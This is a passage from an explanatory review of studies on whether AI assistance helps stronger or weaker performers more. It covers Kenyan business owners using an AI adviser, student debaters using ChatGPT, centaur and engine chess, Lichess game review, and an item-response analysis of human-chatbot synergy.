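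Otis and colleagues registered three ways of splitting the sample before giving anyone access: by earlier performance, by gender and by previous use of ChatGPT. They therefore did not choose the splits after seeing the results. Even if there were no real differences, three independent tests would have about a 14 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" result. Only the split by performance was significant, and it remained so after a correction for the number of tests, which raised its p-value from 0.01 to 0.03.

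The size of the difference is much less certain, with a margin of error that runs from a trivial gap to a very large one. Statistically significant estimates from noisy studies also tend to be too large. The results are weakest when Otis and colleagues use a scale similar to a logarithm, which gives more weight to proportional changes in small businesses. They consider that scale unsuitable because it distorts revenues and profits near zero.

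The evidence for the stronger half's often-quoted 15 per cent gain is weaker than the evidence for the weaker half's loss. After correction for multiple tests, the p-value is 0.09 for the gain and 0.02 for the loss. In December 2023, Otis and colleagues reported that high performers had gained just over 20 per cent. In the abstract of the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, they write only that high performers "may have benefited".

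The team also used machine learning to predict which owners would benefit. The half predicted to benefit more gained 0.35 SD, and the other half lost 0.27 SD. The share of high performers was 34 percentage points larger in the first group than in the second. This is further evidence that the adviser affected owners differently, but it comes from the same 640 people, so it can't replace a second trial. The experiment supports a difference in effect between high and low performers, and probably some harm to the low performers, but it doesn't establish that AI advice raises a good business's profits by 15 per cent.

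### Did weaker owners ask about harder problems?

The team has given two explanations for the difference. In February 2024, Otis and colleagues argued that weaker owners had asked about harder problems. One wrote that low demand was driving a shop into bankruptcy, while another owner with a thriving cereals shop asked how to expand. Good advice may do little for a failing shop with little money to act on it, and acting on it may use up what money is left.

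If people choose which problems to bring to an AI, the gap between stronger and weaker people can widen even when the AI helps the weaker ones more with every kind of problem. Suppose AI advice had these effects on profits.

| Problem | Effect for a weak owner | Effect for a strong owner |
|---|---|---|
| Expanding a healthy business | +12% | +10% |
| Rescuing a failing one | −8% | −10% |

If weak owners ask about rescue four times out of five, their profits change by 0.2 × 12 − 0.8 × 8 = −4 per cent on average. If strong owners ask about expansion four times out of five, theirs change by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = +6 per cent. In an experiment that set everyone the same problem, AI would narrow the gap. Noy and Zhang's writers and the consultants were assigned their tasks, so those experiments could not have detected any widening caused by people choosing different tasks.

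There is little evidence that weaker business owners in Kenya asked harder questions. To measure difficulty, the researchers used software to score how closely each question resembled a description of a business in deep trouble. Stronger owners' questions scored 0.22 SD lower, with a p-value of 0.10. For that gap to explain the whole difference in results, a one-SD increase in difficulty would have to worsen the effect of AI by about 1.2 SD, several times more than any effect in the trial. The scores may be too crude to capture the real difference in difficulty. They may also partly reflect the state of the owners' businesses rather than the difficulty of their questions.

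By August 2024 the team had dropped this explanation, although Imas's 2026 review still gives it. In the revised paper, Otis and colleagues report that strong and weak owners asked about similar topics, and that a model trained on the questions correctly predicted which half an owner belonged to only 49 per cent of the time, with a margin of error from 42 to 58 per cent. This doesn't rule out the earlier finding. If the halves differed by only 0.22 SD in question difficulty, even an ideal model using that difference would be right just 54 per cent of the time, which is within the margin of error.

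### Did they choose worse advice?

The current explanation is that the stronger and weaker halves of owners received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. Owners received about 24 suggestions each on average, some generic and some specific to their business. Stronger owners with AI described changes such as renting out gaming accessories in an internet café or finding another source of power for blackouts. They also used about 20 per cent more uncommon words than stronger owners without AI, which suggests their changes were more specific. Weaker owners more often described advertising or cutting prices. The table shows the approximate share of owners who mentioned discounts or advertising when asked how they had changed their business.

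| Owners | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker half | 41% | 53% |
| Stronger half | 55% | 50% |

Price cuts and advertising lose money if they don't bring in enough customers. But weaker owners with AI mentioned these steps about as often as stronger owners without it, so the steps can't be a sign of bad management in general. They would have to suit the weaker businesses less well, and counting words in survey answers can't show whether they did.

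The owners who turned to discounts or advertising because of the AI are also too few to account for the whole loss. They made up twelve in every hundred weaker owners, so each would have had to lose about two thirds of their income to cause the average loss of 8 per cent across the weaker half. Perhaps the rest of the loss came from owners who would have cut prices anyway but cut them further, or from other poor choices.

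Otis and colleagues call this part of their work exploratory. A better test would give every owner the same list of suggestions and record which ones they adopted, or randomly vary whether the adviser offered generic advice. The team suggests in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) giving the tool an owner's accounts and other business data, so it can filter out advice that doesn't fit. Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that human coaches might also help. The tool's design may matter a great deal. Klinger (2024), in *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised*, mentions unpublished work by Otis in which a different adviser had quite different results with similar owners.

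### A university debating competition

Student debaters, unlike the business owners, did not choose their problems. In *When GenAI increases inequality* (2024; published in *Management Science* in November 2026), Roldán-Monés organised one-on-one debates among 142 undergraduates at two Spanish universities in March and April 2023. The topics were economic policy questions, such as rent control and the retirement age. Each student spoke for three minutes, then had two more to rebut the opponent and conclude.

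Nobody could use ChatGPT in the first round, which measured baseline ability. A randomly chosen half then had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, while the others took a break. Both groups had 45 minutes to prepare for up to three more debates, in separate rooms. The trained group could use ChatGPT, and the other group had only the ordinary internet. Opponents and sides were also assigned at random.

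Three judges, all former debating champions or debating teachers, scored each recording without knowing about the experiment. They awarded up to ten points for each of five criteria: clarity, credible evidence, rhetoric, rebuttal and the strength of the arguments compared with the opponent's. ChatGPT raised the total by about 0.7 points out of 50, or 0.15 SD, which could easily be chance. The experiment was too small to reliably detect an average effect below about 0.4 SD.

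Students with merit scholarships gained far more than the others. The table gives average scores, adjusted for first-round performance and other characteristics.

| Students | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain from assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit scholarship | 30.2 | 33.75 | 3.55 |
| No scholarship | 30.52 | 30.99 | 0.47 |

The difference in gains is statistically significant, but it depends on only about 9 scholarship students in the ChatGPT group (13 per cent) and 12 in the control group (17 per cent). A few unusually good or bad speakers could change the result considerably. A scholarship also reflects academic ability rather than skill at debating.

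Dividing students by their first-round scores uses the whole sample and comes closer to measuring baseline ability. The upper half gained from ChatGPT and the lower half did not. As in Kenya, comparing each half with its own control group guards against regression to the mean. The working paper gives the upper half's gain as 0.47 SD in one place and 0.8 SD in another, so its size is unclear. Neither half was near the maximum score, so a ceiling effect is unlikely.

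Roldán-Monés's explanation is that debaters have to pick out good material, remember it and use it against an opponent who may say something unexpected, so they can't just paste in an answer. The judges' scores fit this account. Scholarship students improved on four of the five criteria, including evidence and rebuttal. The other students' only definite gain was in the clarity of their position, for which a ready-made structure is enough. Their scores for credible evidence fell slightly, though this could be chance. GPT-3.5 often invented references, so students who couldn't recognise a doubtful claim may have repeated it.

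The debating scores of students without scholarships hardly rose, yet these students rated the tool 36 points more useful, on a 100-point scale, than similar students rated the ordinary internet. They seem to have misjudged the tool's benefit, as METR's developers did, or they may have valued the effort it saved.

### What the two settings have in common

In both experiments, people had to decide what to ask and then do something difficult with the answer. Support agents, by contrast, received suggested replies without asking and could send them unchanged. A business owner who is told that customers like loyalty schemes still has to design one, pay for it and persuade people to join. Copying probably produced much of the narrowing in the performance gap among writers, but it does little for the owner or the debater.

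Difficulty using the AI's answer seems to matter more than the choice of problem, because the gap widened even though the debaters' topics were assigned. Stronger participants may have known more about the subject or been better at working with AI, a skill known as collaborative ability. The experiments can't separate these possibilities.

Competition can also cancel the benefit of AI assistance. With ChatGPT, a student was about 10 percentage points more likely to win against an opponent without it, but no more likely to win against an opponent who also had it. Both estimates were imprecise, but only one person can win a debate, so ChatGPT can't raise both students' chances of winning. Similarly, a shopkeeper's discount may attract few new customers if the shop next door matches it, and both shops then earn less.

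Neither experiment varied how open-ended or competitive the work was, so the results don't prove that either condition causes gaps to widen. Both also took place in 2023, when many participants were new to chatbots and the models were far weaker than today's. A current model that asked owners about their costs and competitors before giving advice might protect weaker owners from some bad decisions, but it might also give strong owners better ideas to build on.

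### The disowned paper on materials scientists

For several months, the most striking evidence that AI widens performance gaps came from a paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at MIT. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, posted in November 2024, described an AI tool for designing materials at an American company with more than 1,000 researchers. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials, and the output of the top tenth rose by 81 per cent. Futurism reports that *The Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered the findings. Toner-Rodgers submitted the paper to the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*.

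After others raised concerns about the research, MIT carried out a confidential review. MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (MIT Economics, 16 May 2025) that it had asked the site hosting the paper to withdraw it and had contacted the journal. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* quotes MIT's conclusion that it had "no confidence in the veracity of the research". Because the review was confidential, readers can't check which parts of the paper, if any, might be sound. The paper is therefore not evidence for or against widening, and the conclusions of any review that relied on it need to be reconsidered without it.

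Without that paper, the randomised evidence that AI widens the gap between stronger and weaker performers consists mainly of the Kenyan trial, the debating competition and the trial with 40 sales agents in which a chatbot took over the easy part of the job. These three modest experiments show that AI may not always help weaker performers most, but they are too few to establish how often it helps stronger performers more.

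Researchers are now running further trials with small businesses. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes one in Kampala with an AI adviser designed to help owners understand their customers and increase demand. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (Cirera, 2026) describes another, with a final survey planned for 2027. Both trials measure business performance, so they could test the Kenyan result if the researchers compare owners by how well their businesses were doing beforehand.

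## Chess and Go players working with engines

The experiments with Kenyan business owners and Spanish debaters relied on noisy measures, such as reported profits and judges' scores. Chess offers better measures, because players build up ratings over years and a computer can grade every move. Chess programs, called engines, have also improved from weaker than the best human players to far stronger, so researchers can study how a person's contribution changes as the machine improves. When players can consult engines during play, amateurs have beaten grandmasters, and ordinary chess skill now barely predicts results. But when people use an engine only to review finished games, the stronger players seem to gain more.

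### Ratings and graded moves

The standard measure of chess skill is the Elo rating, which rises when a player does better than expected and falls when they do worse. The gap between two ratings predicts the average score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A player rated *d* points below the opponent can expect to score 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400)), which is 0.09 at a gap of 400 points and 0.003 at 1,000. Because a rating reflects many games, luck affects it much less than it affects the grade on a single first task, so regression to the mean is a smaller problem.

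An engine can also estimate a player's chance of winning before and after each move, and any drop measures how serious the mistake was. Researchers can therefore see whether someone is playing better even when their results don't show it because of their opponent's strength. Some people enter tournaments both with and without engines, so researchers can compare the same players under nearly the same rules.

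### The amateurs who beat grandmasters

Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, tried engine-assisted chess in 1998, a year after he lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) recalls beating the grandmaster Veselin Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, then drawing 3–3 a month later when each player used an engine on a PC. Kasparov concluded that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. He may be right, but a 4–0 win is an extreme result, so the next match would probably have been closer even without engines.

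In 2005 the website Playchess began a series of "freestyle" tournaments that allowed any kind of help. Entrants could let an engine play alone or choose moves together with one, a pairing known as a centaur. Two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first tournament under the name ZackS. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their American ratings as 1685 and 1398. In the final they beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from computers and a colleague rated above 2600. Without computers, a player rated 1,000 points below an opponent could expect to score about three points in 1,000 games.

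Kasparov famously argued that weak players with a machine and a better process had beaten strong players with a machine and a worse process. *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (ChessBase, 2005), the winners' own account, describes that process. They usually picked up to three candidate moves, investigated different ones separately, then compared the evaluations of two engines, Shredder and Fritz. They had studied how each engine misjudged certain positions. Stephen had also tested one of their openings in hundreds of online engine games, and in the decisive game they were still following their preparation at move 17. Later in that game they rejected the move almost every engine rated highest, because they thought another would force Dobrov to misplace his queen.

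ZackS won the final narrowly, with one win and three draws, so a single different result could have tied the match. They also admitted that they had probably been in a losing position during one game in an earlier round. But luck probably doesn't explain everything, since Cramton qualified for the final of the eighth tournament in 2008, according to ChessBase.

### What the tournament records show

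The second tournament, in 2006, is a better test of whether chess skill still mattered, because the records cover the whole field, not just the winner. Nickel (2006) reports in *Freestyle tournament* that 146 entrants competed for eight places in the final. About 30 entrants held international titles, including 11 grandmasters. Only two titled players qualified, about 7 per cent of them, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else. In ordinary chess, titled players would probably have taken nearly all the places.

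The same records show that a human and an engine together do not always beat an engine alone. Vigi Varkey, a programmer unknown in chess, entered the Rybka engine on a single PC and let it play without intervening. It won the main stage with 7.5 points out of 8, and nobody else scored more than 6. Only 24 entrants let their engines play alone throughout, but Nickel's report lists four pure engines among the finalists. The other four finalists were centaurs, from a field of nearly 100. Unattended engines were therefore about four times as likely as centaurs to reach the final.

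This doesn't prove that the humans made their engines worse. Most of the unattended entries ran Rybka. Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who also competed, thought most centaurs used the more familiar Fritz and Shredder. Choosing the right engine may have mattered more than intervening in its play. The organisers had also cut the thinking time from 60 minutes per player to 45, and many centaurs spent eight hours a day analysing without a break.

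Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, write that a centaur team consistently took first place in the freestyle tournaments. The 2006 champion, Hydra, may be an exception. Hydra was a chess computer with 64 processors, and the count of four pure engines in the final is correct only if it includes Hydra. But Nickel (2008), in *Freestyle*, credits the champion with experience of correspondence chess, which implies that a person was involved. In 2005, two Hydra machines were both eliminated in the main stage, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

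In 2007 a 32-processor machine playing alone won the main stage of the sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It finished only sixth in the final. Nickel, in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, reports that the winning team was led by Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka and was an international master, one title below grandmaster. Well-prepared players using engines could thus still beat unattended engines, but not reliably. From the seventh tournament on, players had to enter every move by hand, so engines could no longer play automatically.

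Nickel also lists what the first seven champions had in common: advanced knowledge of engines, good opening preparation and strong hardware. Only three of the seven had a titled player. Without the same information about the losers, the list can't show which of these advantages decided the results. Calling all the champions' hardware strong is also generous, since ZackS won with three ordinary home computers.

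### The same players with and without engines

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared how well ratings predicted results in three kinds of tournament. In conventional chess, people play unaided, while in centaur chess they may consult an engine at any time. In engine chess, the engine plays by itself, but people choose, configure and supervise it. They collected data on all official centaur and engine tournaments held up to 2017 and found 112 players who also had international ratings. These players' ratings averaged slightly above 1800, close to the worldwide average for rated players, while their engines' ratings averaged 3155.

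The table shows how the odds changed for a player whose own rating was one SD (183 points) higher, calculated from the published estimates. A value of 1 means the rating made no difference.

| Tournament | Games analysed | Odds of winning rather than drawing | Odds of losing rather than drawing | Share of games drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 4,929 | × 2.4 | × 0.48 | 39% |
| Centaur | 905 | × 1.0 | × 0.85 | 54% |
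| Engine | 122 | too imprecise | too imprecise | 77% |

In conventional chess, the higher rating raised the chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In centaur chess, it didn't help players win and only slightly reduced their chance of losing. The estimates are precise enough to rule out an effect on winning anywhere near as large as in conventional chess. Players who often overlook simple tactics gain the most from an engine that never does. Moves that a later engine rated as clearly bad were only 16 per cent as frequent in centaur games as in conventional ones.

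The evidence from engine chess is much weaker. With only 122 games, the margin of error for the effect of a player's own rating easily includes the effect found in conventional chess. The opponent's rating still seemed to matter, with an effect on winning about two thirds as large as in conventional chess (p = 0.07).

Frequent draws also create a ceiling effect. When both sides rarely make mistakes, the better player has few chances to win, so the narrower gap in results may overstate how much engines even out the quality of play.

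Players still differed consistently in the tournaments with engines. Krakowski and colleagues attribute this to skill in choosing, tuning and supervising engines, which they found to be unrelated, or even negatively related, to ordinary chess skill. This skill is a form of collaborative ability, and their explanation fits the freestyle records. But they measured the skill mainly by players' earlier results in the same kind of tournament. A player who always had a faster computer or a better opening file would also score well on that measure, so the study's evidence that the differences last is stronger than its evidence for what causes them.

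### Simulated centaurs

Tournament records rarely show how a centaur's engine would have done playing the same games alone. Shoresh and Loewenstein made this comparison by simulating both members of the team. For the human, they used Maia, a neural network trained to imitate human players, in a version rated 1900. The engine was Leela, a neural network that learned chess only by playing against itself.

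Maia and Leela played as a team against the engine Stockfish. If they recommended the same move, the team played it. Otherwise a third program, the "manager", chose between their two moves. The researchers tested several managers over 1,000 games each, playing 500 openings once as each colour. In the first experiment Maia and Leela were about equally strong.

| Who played | Average score per game |
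|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team with a strong engine as manager, shallowest search | 0.48 |
| Team with a strong engine as manager, best result | 0.50 |
| Team with a manager trained on game results | 0.54 |
| Team with an "oracle" as manager | 0.80 |

When the manager chose between the two members' moves at random, the team scored between what each member scored alone, so mixing two styles of play brought no benefit by itself. The team gained only when the manager could identify which member's move was better.

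A stronger chess engine was at most a slightly better manager. At its deepest search, the expert engine would have scored 0.94 playing its own moves, but the team it managed scored at most 0.50. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that it misjudged what would happen next. An engine rates a move as if it will also play the rest of the game. It may therefore choose a sharp attack that wins with perfect play but that Maia and Leela can't carry out. A grandmaster working with an engine might make a similar mistake, which would fit the poor results of titled players in 2006.

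The trained manager had no instruction in chess and was given only the position, not the recommended moves. It learned from game outcomes which partner to rely on in which positions. Its score of 0.54 is the better evidence of synergy because this manager couldn't have played the game itself, whereas the expert engine would do far better playing alone.

The oracle shows how much the team could gain in theory from perfect choices. When Maia and Leela disagreed, it played out the rest of the game after each move, using the opponent's actual program to predict the replies, and chose the move with the better outcome. No real player can do that. Some of the oracle's advantage came from foreseeing the opponent's moves. This would help even a team of two similar players, so 0.80 overstates how well Maia and Leela complement each other.

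The researchers then paired the same Maia with stronger and stronger versions of Leela, against a stronger opponent each time. Both the expert and the trained manager still scored higher than Leela alone in the least lopsided of these teams, but neither did in the other two. The oracle still found useful moves from Maia, but chose them sparingly. The weaker partner's valuable contributions seem to consist of a few decisions that are hard to recognise in advance. The simulation leaves out much of what human centaurs do, such as preparing openings, questioning an engine's evaluation or exploring a line together.

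### Who reviews their games with an engine

Many chess players use engines to study games they have already played, though most never compete as centaurs (human-engine teams). On Lichess, a free chess website, players can use the engine Stockfish to grade every move of a finished game and show better alternatives.

Riedl and Bogert (2024), in *Who Benefits from AI?*, studied 52,251 Lichess users over more than five years. Lichess shows whether a game was analysed but not who requested the analysis, so they used 403,010 games against computer opponents, where the human player almost certainly requested any analysis. They counted only each player's first 50 such games.

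Players reviewed 15 per cent of their games, and 71 per cent of players never reviewed any. Those who reviewed some but not all of their games asked for analysis after 21 per cent of wins and only 11 per cent of losses, although a lost game usually contains more mistakes to learn from. Players rated one standard deviation higher had about 23 per cent higher odds of reviewing a loss and almost the same odds of reviewing a win.

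Riedl and Bogert also argue that, after accounting for changes in motivation, players are slightly more inclined to review losses than wins. The evidence for this is poor. In one version of the adjusted analysis, the standard error is nine times the size of the estimate, and in another the estimate has the opposite sign. The finding about stronger players is more reliable because it was almost the same with and without the adjustment.

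People who reviewed more games improved more, but they may also have been keener and practised more in other ways. Riedl and Bogert tried to isolate the effect of the feedback by using differences in access, based on whether a player had already discovered the feature and how many other people were using it that day. With this adjustment, the average learning gain disappeared. The method is weaker than random assignment because players often discover a feature when they become keener, though Riedl and Bogert adjusted for time on the site and games played.

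They also conclude that engine feedback widens the skill gap, because stronger players use it more often and more productively. This can only be true if stronger players gained from the feedback while weaker ones gained nothing or lost ground, as the business owners in Kenya appeared to. Otherwise, the growing gap reflects differences in motivation that the adjustment missed. The result suggests that offering everyone the same free tutor may not help everyone equally. The same problem arises with school pupils who decide for themselves when to use AI.

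### What the strongest players have learned

Professional players of Go, a board game about surrounding territory, also compete without AI but can study with it. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, cites a large analysis of professional games in which human decisions became better and more novel after superhuman Go programs appeared. This suggests that studying with AI improved the unaided play of people who were already experts. However, a comparison over time can't fully separate the effect of the programs from other changes in how professionals train, and it doesn't show whether weaker players would learn more or less.

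An increase in novelty is compatible with Riedl and Bogert's finding that engine feedback made Lichess players' strategies more alike, because players can all abandon traditional moves for the same new ones. Riedl and Bogert based their finding on 42 major updates to the platform, which they treated as natural experiments.

An experiment with four elite chess grandmasters tested learning from a machine more directly. As Ciancarini and Pareschi describe it, Schut and colleagues (2025) extracted ideas from the internal workings of AlphaZero, a self-taught chess program. They kept the ideas that were absent from human games and seemed teachable, then showed the grandmasters positions illustrating them. The grandmasters performed better afterwards. Four people are too few to show how much such teaching helps, but the result suggests that even the best players can learn from a machine.

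### What a person adds to a far stronger engine

Chess engines are now far stronger than people. By the Elo formula, an average player in the tournament comparison would score about four points in 10,000 games against an average engine from the same study, although human and engine ratings are not perfectly comparable. Current engines are even stronger. Riedl and Bogert give Stockfish 16's rating as 3641 and calculate that Magnus Carlsen, at his peak rating of 2882, could expect to win 12 games in 1,000 against it.

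A person who overrules an engine helps only if the good interventions gain more in total than the bad ones lose. If a good intervention gains as much as a bad one loses, the person has to be right more than half the time. As the engine improves, it leaves fewer mistakes to correct, but a person can still replace an excellent move with a terrible one. Ciancarini and Pareschi therefore argue that human intervention in choosing moves can become mainly a source of error.

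Some think people can still contribute by setting goals, choosing tools and handling exceptions. In freestyle chess, choosing the tool was clearly valuable. An entrant who picked Rybka in 2006 had an advantage over those who stayed with a familiar program. That advantage is smaller now that everyone can download the same top engine, Stockfish, for free.

Correspondence chess, in which players can use engines and take far longer over each move, gives a person the best chance of finding something the engine has missed. But two players who follow a top engine will probably draw, as happened in 77 per cent of the engine games up to 2017. To win, one of them would have to find a better move than the engine's or lead the game into a position that the opponent's engine evaluates incorrectly. The simulated teams suggest that such opportunities may exist even when one partner is much weaker, but that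 neither chess expertise nor training on results was enough to find them reliably.

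## Separating skill with AI from skill alone

Chess tournaments suggest that working well with an engine is a different skill from playing well, but the evidence is indirect. Giving the same people comparable questions with and without AI separates the two skills more directly. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, used such data to estimate both abilities for each of 667 people, with an approach that grew out of research on human groups. They conclude that AI narrows the gap between people who are strong and weak alone, but that people who are better at working with AI, a partly separate skill, gain more from it. Their data support less well their claim that people and chatbots together achieve more than copying can explain.

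### Collective intelligence in human groups

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single factor called general intelligence. In *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) looked for a similar factor in groups. They randomly assigned 699 people to 192 groups of two to five. The groups solved puzzles, negotiated, brainstormed and made moral decisions, and those that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest.

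According to *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025), a later study of pairs, the group factor explained 43 to 44 per cent of the variation in scores. It had a correlation of 0.52 with a group's results at computer draughts, 0.28 with its results on an architectural design task, and only about 0.15 with its members' average intelligence. Groups scored higher if their members took turns speaking more equally and did well on Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test of recognising emotions from photographs of eyes.

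Theory of mind is the ability to infer what others know, feel or intend. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014) found that scores on the eyes test, which measures this ability, predicted collective intelligence equally well in groups that met in person and groups that communicated only by text. If inferring a partner's thoughts helps even when people can't see each other, a similar skill might help them work with a chatbot.

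But the evidence for collective intelligence is disputed. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) reviewed 14 studies and found an average correlation of 0.26 between the group factor and performance on other tasks. Every attempt by Woolley and her co-authors to reproduce the factor had succeeded, while every independent attempt had partly or completely failed. Around 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect the main correlations reliably. The eyes test is also a doubtful measure, because many people score near the top. So theory of mind is a reasonable guess about what makes someone good at working with AI, but research on groups doesn't establish it.

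### Ability minus difficulty

Counting right answers is an unfair way to compare people who answered different questions. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, deals with this by estimating the ability of each person and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

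Here e is about 2.718. The Elo formula has the same shape, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|
| −1 | 27% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 3 | 95% |

Someone with an ability of 1 has a 73 per cent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 per cent chance on one of difficulty 2. If two people each get two questions out of three right, the one who had harder questions receives the higher ability estimate.

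The ability scale also makes gains near the top easier to compare. One extra unit of ability might raise one person's chance of a correct answer by 23 percentage points, from 50 to 73 per cent, and another's by only 7, from 88 to 95 per cent. The scale reduces the ceiling effect but doesn't remove it, because someone who gets everything right might have managed much harder questions. Under the formula, the chance also falls towards zero on very hard questions, whereas anyone who guesses on a question with four options will be right a quarter of the time.

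### Two abilities for each person

Riedl and Weidmann give each person *i* a solo ability, θ, and a collaborative ability, κ. Each question *j* has a difficulty β for people working alone and an adjustment γ for how much harder or easier it becomes with AI. The quantities that go into the formula for the chance of a right answer are:

- **Alone:** θᵢ − βⱼ
- **With AI:** κᵢ − (βⱼ + γⱼ)

A person's boost from AI is the difference κ − θ. Suppose a question has a difficulty of 0.5 for people working alone and an adjustment of −0.5 for AI use, so its difficulty with AI is 0. Of two imaginary people, one could be more likely to answer it correctly alone and the other more likely to answer it correctly with AI.

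| Person | Solo ability | Collaborative ability | Chance alone | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 62% | 73% |
| Ben | 0 | 1.5 | 38% | 82% |

A model with one ability per person could not describe this pair, since Anna is better alone and Ben is better with AI.

The data came from *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), which used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a standard test for language models. People recruited online answered three questions alone and then nine others with a chatbot, earning a small bonus for each right answer. The study randomly assigned the questions each person got in each phase and the model behind their chatbot, which was either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Some people had to try each question themselves before consulting the chatbot, while the rest could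 use it immediately.

People working alone got 55.5 per cent of the answers right. GPT-4o alone scored 71 per cent and Llama 39 per cent. After adjusting for question difficulty and people's ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that access to GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and access to Llama by 16. The scores of people using the two models differed by only about six points, although the models' own scores differed by 32.

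Because the solo questions always came first, practice could have inflated these gains and tiredness could have hidden some of them. Riedl and Weidmann checked this by looking at the people who answered a second set of questions alone before consulting the chatbot. Those people did slightly worse the second time, so the fixed order probably made the gains look a little too small.

Three answers provide little information about one person's solo ability. The model therefore pulls each estimate towards the average, so that three lucky guesses don't inflate someone's estimate. Riedl and Weidmann accept that the estimates are too imprecise to rank individuals and draw conclusions only about the whole group. They found no participant with a clearly negative expected boost, but AI may still have harmed some people, because a modest loss for one person would be hard to detect with so few answers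 each.

### Did people do more than copy?

Llama scored lower alone than people did, yet people did better with it than without it. This is weaker evidence against copying than it looks, because the scores of 71 and 39 per cent come from tests in which the models had to reply with a single letter. Chatbots normally write out their reasoning, which helps them with problems that take several steps. Chang and colleagues also let both models answer freely, as in the conversations. The table averages their results over all 396 questions.

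| Model | Alone, one letter | Alone, free text | Together with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 87% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 64% | 71% |

People using GPT-4o scored higher than the model alone did when it could answer only with a single letter, but well below what it scored when it could write freely. On average, they would have done better to give it the full question and copy its answer. People using Llama scored higher than either people alone or Llama alone, which is evidence of synergy with the weaker model.

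Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 cases in which someone talked with GPT-4o but gave a wrong answer to a question that it always got right when it received the full text. GPT-4o had given the person the right answer in only 36 per cent of these cases. Often people had asked a related but different question, or left out information needed to solve the problem. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting of the question, so people had to type their own messages. Some of the measured collaborative ability may therefore be patience in retyping a question accurately, which matters less when people can paste.

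Riedl and Weidmann used several tests to check that people were not merely copying the AI's answers. In one, they separated the questions the AI could solve alone from those it could not. People improved on both, by 1.40 units on the questions the AI could solve and 0.80 on the others. Someone with an even chance of answering correctly alone would rise to 80 per cent on the first kind and 69 per cent on the second. People who did well with AI on one kind of question also tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.80.

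These results are not persuasive, because Riedl and Weidmann used the one-letter scores to decide which questions the chatbot couldn't solve. On high-school mathematics, GPT-4o got 49 per cent right with a single letter and 85 per cent in free text, so in conversation it could answer many of the questions classed as unsolvable, and people could have improved on those by copying its answers.

The same problem affects a test of whether people knew when to trust the AI. Riedl and Weidmann took 1,395 cases in which either the person's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. They added the rate at which people kept their own right answers to the rate at which they switched to the AI's right answers. Someone who chose without regard to which answer was right would score 1, and people scored 1.47. But if GPT-4o failed the one-letter test and then gave the right answer in conversation,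 a person who kept their own right answer was agreeing with the AI, not overruling it.

A later analysis in the paper avoids this problem by using the free-text scores. It covers questions that the person and the AI would each probably have got wrong alone. On these, people with AI scored 4.6 points higher (uncertainty range 0.9 to 8.1) than if they had always relied on whichever of the two was more accurate. This is the paper's best evidence that people did more in conversation than copy the AI's answers, though the effect is far smaller than the overall gains of 16 and 24 points.

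### Advice without a conversation

Riedl and Weidmann also applied their method to an experiment in which they expected no synergy, to check that it did not find synergy everywhere. In that experiment, Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked 1,621 people either to judge whether book and beer reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI's answer, its confidence and an explanation, but could not ask it questions.

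| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book reviews | 87.7% | 84.0% | 91.2% | +6.3 points | −10.9 points |
| Beer reviews | 81.5% | 84.0% | 88.9% | +11.3 points | −13.2 points |
| Logic questions | 58.2% | 65.0% | 69.3% | +24.7 points | −14.2 points |

On all three tasks, people with AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. But they gained only where the AI was right, and on all 23 items it got wrong, they did worse than people without it. They must have used some judgement, since following the AI every time would only have matched its score. Still, they achieved only 21 to 38 per cent of the improvement possible from always taking the AI's right answers and otherwise working alone.

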